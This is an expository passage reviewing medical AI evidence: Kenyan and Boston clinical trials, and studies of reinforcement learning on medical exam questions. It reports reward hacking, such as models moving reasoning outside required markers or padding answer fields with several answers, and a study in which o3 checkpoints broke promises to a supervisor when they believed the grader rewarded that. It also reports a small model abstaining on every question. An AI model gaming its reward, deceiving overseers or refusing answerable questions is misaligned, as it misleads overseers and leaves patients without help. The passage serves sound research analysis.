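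*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers at 15 clinics whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the panel found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. The reductions therefore mean roughly one fewer diagnostic error in 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in 14.

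This result took active management by Penda as well as the software. In the first month, officers who saw the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the software recorded warnings without displaying them. Managers then coached the officers and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the benefit grew after that. A clinic that only installs the software should not expect the same benefit.

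But the panel saw only the records, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. Some of the apparent improvement in care could have been better note-taking, as the Kano study suggests. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs the tool, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel.

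*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients treated with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 treated without it (2.0%).

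Adjusting for the clinic and the officer reversed the direction of the result, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted figure is fairer because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. But a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of any benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

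As in the first study, the records improved. Reviewers had about 1.7 times the odds of rating the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts this finding in its headline. Yet officers in the two groups did not differ detectably in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly, recognised high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children. If decisions had improved as much as the records, we would expect some difference on these measures, though a few of the comparisons included few patients.

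Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. A better model would not have changed how the officers responded. Like Bean's participants and the American physicians, they left much of the useful advice unused.

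Agweyu and colleagues write that AI Consult "was safe", because reviewers linked none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to it. Elsewhere they are more careful, warning that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harm or to show that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Norcini described the same difficulty in judging doctors by their patients' outcomes, and it applies to any medical AI that works well enough for severe harm to be rare.

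### AMIE with patients in Boston

Unlike AI Consult, AMIE talks directly with patients. It had already done well against doctors in an OSCE with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview patients by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, about a year newer than those in Bean's trial. One hundred patients finished the interview, and 98 of them kept their appointment.

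AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), and its first choice was right for 55 (56%). Physicians compared its diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors without knowing which were which. They rated the two sets about equally good, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cheaper to carry out.

These are respectable results for a system that couldn't examine anybody. But the doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so they were not working independently of it. The same problem affects the 90% figure. The researchers took each final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed it, and it often rested on the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's suggestions. Accuracy was still high among the 46 patients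 with a test-confirmed diagnosis, which is reassuring, although it was somewhat higher among the other 52.

A physician watched every conversation by video link, with instructions to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE seemed likely to cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop, but no one had to. Supervisors did speak to patients in three conversations, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

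The missing advice about when to seek emergency care deserves more attention than the headline result that there were no safety stops. Errors of omission like this one made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and a patient using the chatbot alone would have had no supervisor to supply the advice.

### What zero events in 98 patients can show

A study with no safety stops does not show that the risk of one is zero. If each conversation has a probability *p* of needing a stop, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible *p* is usually taken as the one that would make this chance 5%:

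(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 98 patients it gives 3/98, or 3.1%, close to the exact answer of 3.0%. The Boston result is therefore compatible with a true rate of one stop in every 33 conversations, or about 30 stops a day in a service that handled 1,000 conversations daily.

| Patients with no events | Highest plausible rate |
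|---|---|
| 98 | 3.1%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and participants had to speak English and use a computer instead of a phone. The pregnant woman with a bladder infection in the MedQA question could not have taken part. Emergencies are presumably more common among people who type their symptoms into a chatbot at night, which would give the chatbot more opportunities to miss one.

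A larger sample helps only if someone would notice the event. Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's patient safety reports in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. With 20,589 visits in the AI group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 6,900. This limit covers only harm that staff recognised, reported and traced to the advice. The reports would probably not include a patient who got worse at home because both the officer and the software had missed the right diagnosis.

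### What the authorities approved in Kenya

Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an independent ethics committee approved the first AI Consult study. They approved research on a tool that advises a clinical officer, which is a much smaller step than allowing a model to treat patients by itself.

Korom and colleagues report that before Penda decided to give the tool to half its officers, its quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version. The team scored the model's advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Sixty-four cases scored 5, 21 scored 4, 14 scored 3 and none scored lower. The remaining record had too little information to judge. Penda's leaders based their confidence on this audit and on officers making all the final decisions, and did not cite a medical exam score among their reasons.

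That was better evidence than a MedQA score, because it came from the clinics' own patients and from advice that officers had received. Penda also kept monitoring the tool's output during the rollout and reviewed any case in which a patient came to harm. But the audit was small. By the rule of three, finding no harmful advice in 99 cases is consistent with a rate as high as about 3%, and Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day. The decision was defensible because the officer could overrule the advice. The Boston and Kano studies also relied on a person for safety. In Boston a physician watched every conversation, and in Kano a physician treated every patient and nobody acted on the model's suggestions.

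## Reinforcement learning on exam questions

Developers also train models on medical exam questions, because a program can mark millions of answers without a doctor's help. This training might make a model better at medicine in general, which would be good for patients, or it might only make the model better at exams, in which case its scores could rise while its advice to patients stayed the same or got worse. Published experiments show that the training raises exam scores and that the gain extends to other exams. Very few experiments test its effect on anything like clinical work, and those are small or indirect.

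### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats four steps hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The model reads a question and writes one or more answers, each with some reasoning and a final letter.
2. A program extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key.
3. The program assigns a reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely and low-reward answers less likely.

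In Med-RLVR, the Microsoft project, Zhang and colleagues used a simple reward rule. The correct letter earns 1, a wrong letter earns 0, and an output that breaks the required format earns −1, whatever letter it contains. The format puts the reasoning between one pair of markers and the letter between another. In the question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, the key is E, for nitrofurantoin, and the rule would give these rewards:

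| Model's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Recognises a bladder infection, rules out drugs that could harm the fetus, answers E | 1 |
| Makes a false statement about the other drugs, answers E | 1 |
| Reasons soundly until the last step, answers A | 0 |
| Uses the answer field to ask whether she is allergic to any antibiotics | 0 |
| Answers E but leaves out the markers | −1 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained a model called AlphaMed with an even simpler rule, 1 for the correct letter and 0 for anything else. They used a popular algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

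advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the whole text of the right answers more likely, including any bad reasoning in them. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

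### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong answer with 0, answering has an average reward of 0.3. Asking for more history has a reward of 0. Guessing has the higher average reward however unsure the model is, because a guess always has some chance of being right. The model doesn't need to calculate this to learn to guess, because training reinforces the guesses that are rewarded.

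A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *k* and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) from answering. This is more than 0 only when

p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*k*) | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

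*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes fixed penalties of this kind as a common approach. An earlier project, TruthRL, used a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident. But a fixed penalty sets the same threshold for every question, whereas a doctor's threshold depends on what is at stake. A doctor who is 60% sure may be confident enough to recommend a cream for a rash, but not to send someone with chest pain home.

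A model may also keep answering every question despite a penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model kept answering because its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 training steps. With that penalty, a model that is right 80% of the time scores higher by always answering than by always abstaining, though it would score highest by abstaining only on the hard problems.

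Even a well-chosen penalty for wrong answers rewards only saying "I don't know". Exam questions supply the whole patient history, so a model can learn from them when to decline to answer, but not what to ask the patient next.

### Med-RLVR and its shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues published Med-RLVR in February 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in ten passes through the MedQA training questions. For comparison, they trained another copy by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answers.

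The two models did about equally well on the MedQA test. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark, the RLVR model scored about 8 points higher. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but some or all of it may exist because the RLVR model wrote out its reasoning first, while the supervised model could only output an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supervised model relied on shortcuts, but they did not test this, and the RLVR model found several shortcuts itself.

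They describe six stages in its training. At first the model did not follow the required format, then it followed it at great length, then it became more concise. In the fourth stage it gave the answer at the top of its reasoning ("The correct answer is C") and explained it afterwards. In the fifth it moved its reasoning outside the markers and left almost nothing between them. In the last stage the reasoning went back between the markers, but some answers still used the earlier shortcuts.

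Zhang and colleagues call these shortcuts reward hacking, because the model earned its reward without the reasoning that the format was supposed to produce. When they penalised the model for announcing its answer early, it used other wordings that revealed the answer. They saw similar patterns in a seven-billion-parameter model. The shortcuts would matter to a doctor who reads the explanation to check the advice, because an explanation written after the answer may be a justification for a guess. Nothing in the reward makes that less likely.

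The team also tried penalising wrong answers. Accuracy fell slightly, and the model revealed its answer early more often. This is weak evidence against such penalties in medicine, because the model had no way to abstain and so could not learn from the penalty when to hold back. The penalty only narrowed the gap in reward between a wrong letter and a badly formatted answer. The team also measured only accuracy, which gives no credit for avoiding a mistake.

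### Gains on exams

Larger projects have reported larger gains. For *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), Chen, Cai and colleagues began with 192,000 questions from the MedQA and MedMCQA training sets. They thought answer options made guessing too easy, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open problems with one correct answer. They also discarded questions that were too easy or had ambiguous answers, which left 40,000. They used half for supervised training on worked solutions and half for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer matched the key.

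Reinforcement learning raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score on MedQA from 69.0% to 72.6%, and its average across the exam benchmarks from 59.8% to 63.9%. Removing the multiple-choice options makes a lucky guess much less likely but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore receive an average reward of 0.37 for answering, and even an answer certain to be wrong would receive more than no answer.

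Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed from two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, without using worked solutions. They used 19,178 multiple-choice questions, which included all of the MedQA training set and about 9,000 questions from MedMCQA. AlphaMed's scores rose on all six benchmarks they tested, four of which are in the table. MedXpertQA is a newer and much harder set of specialist questions.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaMed 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | AlphaMed 70B |
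|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (in training) | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| MedMCQA (in training) | 56.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 58.7% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

("In training" means that the model practised on other questions from the same collection.)

The sizes of these gains are less certain than their direction. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), Fan, Pu and colleagues tested the same untrained 8B model and measured 65.4% on four-option MedQA, which would reduce AlphaMed's gain from 17 points to about 11. Results for the 8B HuatuoGPT-o1 vary even more. Fan and colleagues measured 71.4%, close to its developers' figure, but Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues measured 24.2% in *G3PO* (2026), probably because the marking program could not read many of the model's answers. When Pronesti and colleagues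 trained a 7B model with GRPO on 23,500 medical questions, its average score rose only from 60.0% to 62.7%.

### Transfer to other exams

AlphaMed's gains on MedXpertQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro are good evidence that exam training transfers to other exams, since the model had not been trained on either. The larger model's 11-point gain on MedXpertQA is especially hard to explain by memorisation. *Fleming-R1* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results across several medical exam benchmarks from a more elaborate training method, which also rewarded only the correct answer and the right format.

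The gains that transfer may come more from better use of existing knowledge than from learning new medicine. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 8B model on 1,200 MedQA questions, and its MedQA score rose by 15.5 points. When they trained only on questions that the untrained model had answered correctly five times out of five, the resulting model still beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. It can't have learned many new facts from questions it could already answer. Liu and colleagues worry that if easy questions are enough to raise scores on hard exams, those exams may not measure genuine reasoning.

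Pronesti and colleagues summarise a disagreement over whether RLVR in general mainly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already reach, or brings real gains in reasoning. This matters less for patients than for theory, because a model that reliably produces the correct answers it can reach is better than one that doesn't. But every test that Liu and colleagues count as a transfer from one exam to another still uses questions with fixed answers, and they acknowledge that they could not systematically assess open-ended questions.

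### The same models in other answer formats

In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) tested whether exam training still helps when the answer format changes. They gave each model three kinds of task on four exam benchmarks: choose an option, write a short answer, or write a ranked list of possible answers. A language model judged the written answers. All the models in the table are based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters.

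| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| The team's own model, RLVR on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| The team's own model, RLVR on short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |

AlphaMed scored 9.5%, while its counterpart without exam training scored 43.2%. Exam training may not explain the drop by itself, because Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained their own model on the same multiple-choice questions and it scored 46.3%. They suggest that AlphaMed's longer training or its lack of a separate format reward might explain the difference between the two models. Their experiments give little support to either idea, because doubling the training or removing the format reward hardly changed their model's results.

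AlphaMed probably still had most of the knowledge. Its short-answer score rose to 24.5% when the team asked it to reason step by step, and to 38.4% after further training on short answers. Exam training seems to have made it answer in one particular way. That is easier to fix than missing knowledge, but patients using a chatbot can't retrain the model themselves.

The untrained model's row also shows how misleading a multiple-choice gain can be. It scored 13.4% with options and 43.2% without them, which makes no sense as a measure of medical knowledge. It must have failed to give its choice in the required form. Training on multiple-choice questions then appeared to add 26 points. On short answers, where the untrained model had no such trouble, the team's own version gained only 3. (The short-answer questions are a subset that could stand without options, so the two columns don't cover exactly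 the same questions.)

Training on short answers led to its own form of reward hacking. The program gave the reward if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the model's answer field, so the model started putting several answers there. This raised its reward during training but lowered the judge's score in the final test.

### How a short list of options rewards bad reasoning

Fan and colleagues studied test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model without an answer key. The model answers each test question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. The method has worked well in mathematics, but on four medical multiple-choice sets it raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 63.5% to 67.1%. The model's answers became much more alike, but its most common answer was right no more often than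 before.

To test whether the medical content or the question format was the cause, the team trained the same model separately on two versions of mathematics problems from an American school competition. One version asked for a free answer and the other offered four options, with everything else the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

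For example, suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right only twice. With free answers, three of the wrong ones might agree while the other five all differ. The program wrongly rewards the three that agree and withholds the reward from the two right answers, but it correctly gives nothing to the other five. With four options, the eight wrong answers are spread over only three letters, so five might agree. The program then assigns the wrong reward to seven answers instead of five. In the real experiment, the program assigned the right reward more often than it identified the right answer, by 24.6 percentage points with free answers but only 0.1 with four options.

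Ordinary RLVR avoids the worst of this because an answer key never rewards a wrong letter. RLVR can still reward bad reasoning that leads to the right letter, and this is much more common when there are only a few options. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, while guessing the name of a drug almost never works. Fan and colleagues did not measure this effect with an answer key, but they found that rewarding the quality of each reasoning step raised the medical average to 74.0%, which suggests that the agreement reward had left room for improvement.

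### Transfer to clinical work

A direct test would have simulated or real patients use the same model before and after exam training. None of the exam-training studies described here did this. Pronesti and colleagues came closest, giving their trained models 2,242 open-ended medical questions. Another model, Claude Opus 5, marked the answers against criteria written for each question.

The model trained by ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions met 45.4% of the weighted criteria. A model whose training also took account of the quality of its reasoning met 48.1%. The second model had led by a similar margin on the exams, so its advantage carried over to open answers, at least in this comparison. But Pronesti and colleagues do not report a score for the model before training, so readers cannot tell whether practising on 23,500 exam questions made its open answers better or worse. The test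 also consisted of single questions, so the model never had to take a history.

A less direct comparison is more worrying. Liu and colleagues report that UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical training, scored 75.7% on MedQA, 17 points above the general version. But the general version did better on BRIDGE's clinical text tasks. UltraMedical's developers used worked examples and pairs of better and worse answers, not RLVR, so the result is a warning about medical training in general and can't show what rewarding the correct letter does.

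Two studies did the opposite, training models on clinical tasks and then testing them on exam questions. Their results suggest that clinical ability and exam performance can change independently. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), training a model to seek evidence before diagnosing left its MedQA score almost unchanged, at 52.5% compared with 53.5%. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trained a model in simulated consultations, reports a small gain in diagnosis when the model took the history itself, but no gain on multiple-choice questions about a finished case. These differences were not statistically significant.

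### Confidence and abstention

Exam training could also harm patients by making a model overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. If the reward is 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one, a hesitant right answer gets the same reward as a confident one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR on mathematics made an eight-billion-parameter model more accurate but also more confident when it was wrong, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

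*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why RLVR doesn't correct overconfidence. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the model was highly confident at the end of nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, and these samples contained too few hesitant answers to strengthen. However, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports much better calibration from a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence. *CARE* (2026) used confidence in its reward for questions about medical images. Reinforcement learning alone gave the best accuracy and calibration on closed questions, but open questions needed supervised training first.

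The evidence on abstention is a little closer to medicine. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer, for instance because a necessary fact is missing. Training for reasoning made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining the others, partly because of the RLVR stage. On MediQ, the benchmark's medical set, models almost never abstained when they should have. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their non-reasoning versions. Neither result isolates the effect of training on medical exam questions, because the models had trained on many other things.

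Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did use medical exam questions. They added "I don't know" to the options in MedMCQA, paid 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward *r* for abstaining. Answering then pays when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. These are the results for a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
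|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, option available | | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The results closely match the calculation, with the model abstaining more at each higher threshold. At the highest reward, 82% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 71% before training, but it abstained on two in five questions. At a reward of 0, it made as many mistakes as the untrained model and got fewer questions right, so training seems not to have helped. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points could easily be due to chance.

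Such a reward can also make a model abstain too often, as happened with Granite 3.3 2B, a smaller model in the same study. Before training, it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. When abstaining earned 0, which makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, it abstained on 78% of questions. When abstaining earned 0.3, it abstained on all of them. A chatbot that always abstained would never give dangerous advice, but it wouldn't help the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, who needs an antibiotic.

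### Models that side with their grader

Newble and Jaeger's students left the wards to study from books when the written paper became the exam they could fail. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a comparable tendency in language models, though not in medicine. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs.

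A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

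The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% if they had described it as rewarding honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's honesty therefore depended far more than the early version's on what it believed would earn a reward. In tests of coding style, later versions also sided more often with the grader against users or developers.

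Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding and honesty tasks they tested, and they chose coding partly because they expected the tendency to be strongest there. If a medical model had the same tendency, an exam would be a poor way to detect it. Whenever the answer key agrees with good care, the model would score as well as one whose behaviour depended on the patient's needs. The two models would behave differently in situations the key does not cover, such as a conversation in which the best reply is another question.

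### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all the medical experiments used models with between two and eight billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable, and their developers train them on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and long projects with software tools. A quirk that appears when a small model is trained only on multiple-choice questions may never appear in a model that is also trained to write letters and fix code. AlphaMed's failure on short answers is probably a quirk of this kind, especially since a similarly trained model of the same size did not share it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger, more capable models might be less prone to giving the answer before reasoning, although they saw similar patterns in their seven-billion-parameter model.

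A strong model also has little left to learn from exam questions. If it has a 95% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, all eight of its answers will be right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and it will learn nothing from that question under GRPO. In practice, a strong model tends to get most questions right every time and a few wrong every time, so even fewer questions would affect its training. Developers could use harder questions, but a frontier model's 95% score on MedQA doesn't show that much of its training was on medical exams.

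The incentive to guess, by contrast, doesn't depend on the size of the model or on whether the subject is medicine or mathematics. Any task that gives credit for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention rewards guessing, and a frontier model may have practised on huge numbers of such tasks. GPT-5.2's lack of caution with incomplete histories in the headache simulation is consistent with such training, but being forced to choose a level of urgency could also explain it. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace the behaviour to a particular part of the model's training.

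The o3 experiment is the only one here that followed a frontier developer's own training run, and reward-seeking increased as the run went on. Those versions had no safety training, which a released model would have, and Højmark and colleagues did not show that such training removes the tendency. For medical advice, a developer could settle most of this by training two copies of one version of a strong model, one with exam questions in the mix and one without, then putting both through the same simulated consultations and counting missed emergencies and necessary questions that the model never asked.

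## Training with rubrics, simulated patients and step-by-step rewards

Developers can reward behaviour that is closer to a doctor's work than choosing the right multiple-choice answer. A program can mark a free-text answer against a list of criteria, reward a model for reaching a diagnosis and requesting sensible tests, or give credit for each useful question in a consultation. Models get better at what these rewards measure, and some of the improvement would probably help patients. But each reward is a proxy for good care, and models can learn different shortcuts for each one, such as padding a list of diagnoses or ending a consultation after one question.

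### Rubrics for open answers

The best-known medical rubrics, or lists of marking criteria, come from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its health conversations. A criterion can add points for something a good answer contains or subtract them for something harmful. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers.

The same method can supply a training reward, but physicians are too expensive to write rubrics for thousands of questions, so developers usually have language models write them. The Chinese company Baichuan did this for Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters. The company trained the model through conversations with a simulated patient and had another model write criteria to fit each conversation.

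Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, used rubrics to train Qwen3-4B, a small general model. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed, up to ten per question, and the team added two general criteria on accuracy and appropriateness. For each of 5,166 prompts, the model being trained wrote eight answers, and a judge model marked every criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). Apart from a penalty for excessive length, the reward is the average:

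reward = (criteria correct − criteria wrong) / number of criteria

Suppose the rubric for the pregnant woman with a bladder infection has three criteria: prescribe nitrofurantoin, test the urine, and tell her to come back if she develops a fever. One answer meets the first two but says that a fever is nothing to worry about. Another only prescribes nitrofurantoin. Both earn 1/3, although the false reassurance could lead to a kidney infection. NOHARM, by contrast, gives a severe error 25 times the weight of a mild one. Zhu and colleagues have another judge compare answers in pairs, but only when all eight answers earn the same reward.

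The table compares the trained model with its starting point, the three models that proposed its criteria, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained on exam questions. HealthBench-Hard is the hardest part of HealthBench. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Model | HealthBench-Hard | MedXpertQA | MedMCQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.3 | 16.6 | 57.5 | 87.3 |
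| ConRub-Med 4B | 39.0 | 17.0 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 0.0 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.7 | 45.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 46.2 | 84.1 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

HuatuoGPT-o1 beat the rubric-trained model on MedMCQA but scored zero on HealthBench-Hard, so a good exam score doesn't guarantee good marks for open answers. The rubric-trained model's results are odd too. On HealthBench-Hard, it outscored all three models that proposed its criteria, but its score on the specialist questions of MedXpertQA hardly changed. It may have learned to tell patients more of what it already knew, which would be useful. But it has probably also learned what kind of answer scores well against a rubric, because it is hard to believe that a model this small gives much better medical advice than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

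Zhu and colleagues found no HealthBench-Hard questions in their training set, so the model did not simply memorise the test. They also trained it with a judge other than GPT-4.1. Two medical experts reviewed the criteria for 17 questions and rated 99% of them clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of criteria written by a single model, but no clinician assessed the trained model's answers.

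### Long answers

Rubrics that only award points for meeting criteria encourage a model to say more, because an extra claim may meet a criterion and can't lower the score. If a wrong claim instead loses as many points as a right one earns, as on an exam with an equal penalty for wrong answers, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more likely right than wrong.

Zhu and colleagues trained models with both kinds of marking. Yes-or-no marking produced higher rewards in training (about 0.79 compared with 0.75) but a lower average on medical benchmarks (49.3 compared with 51.5). The final ConRub-Med model, which lost marks for errors, wrote the shortest answers of the versions they compared. They call this pattern consistent with reward hacking. The difference in reward is poor evidence for that, because deducting points for errors automatically lowers the score of any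 answer that contains them. The benchmark scores and the shorter answers are better evidence, but the team trained each version only once.

Each version was trained only once, which is a weakness. After training on the agreed rubrics with yes-or-no marking, the model's IFEval score fell from 87.3 to 45.3, and marking errors as −1 did not restore it. The version that added the pairwise comparisons scored 74.7, but those comparisons affected only 90 groups of answers, about 0.6% of the total, so random variation between runs could well explain much of the recovery.

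Examiners had similar trouble with patient management problems and OSCE checklists, which rewarded thoroughness and sometimes ranked trainees above experienced doctors. Subtracting marks for false claims helps, but a model still loses no marks for a true but useless paragraph until its answer becomes very long.

### Rewards for a diagnosis and the tests behind it

Padding an answer helps a model less when it is graded on whether its diagnosis is correct, at least if it has to commit to one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (July 2026), Hua, Hu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 959 cases from pathology, the field in which doctors diagnose disease from tissue samples. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under a microscope. It then lists up to ten possible diagnoses, most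 likely first, and requests tests to tell them apart. After seeing the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

The reward for the list depends on its length and on the position *i* of the right diagnosis:

reward = e^(−i/τ) / (sum of e^(−j/τ) over every position j on the list)

The setting τ controls how strongly the reward favours short lists. Hua and colleagues used 0.8 for cases without test results and 1.5 for cases with them. These are the rewards for a list of five:

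| Position of the right diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Not on the list | 0 | 0 |

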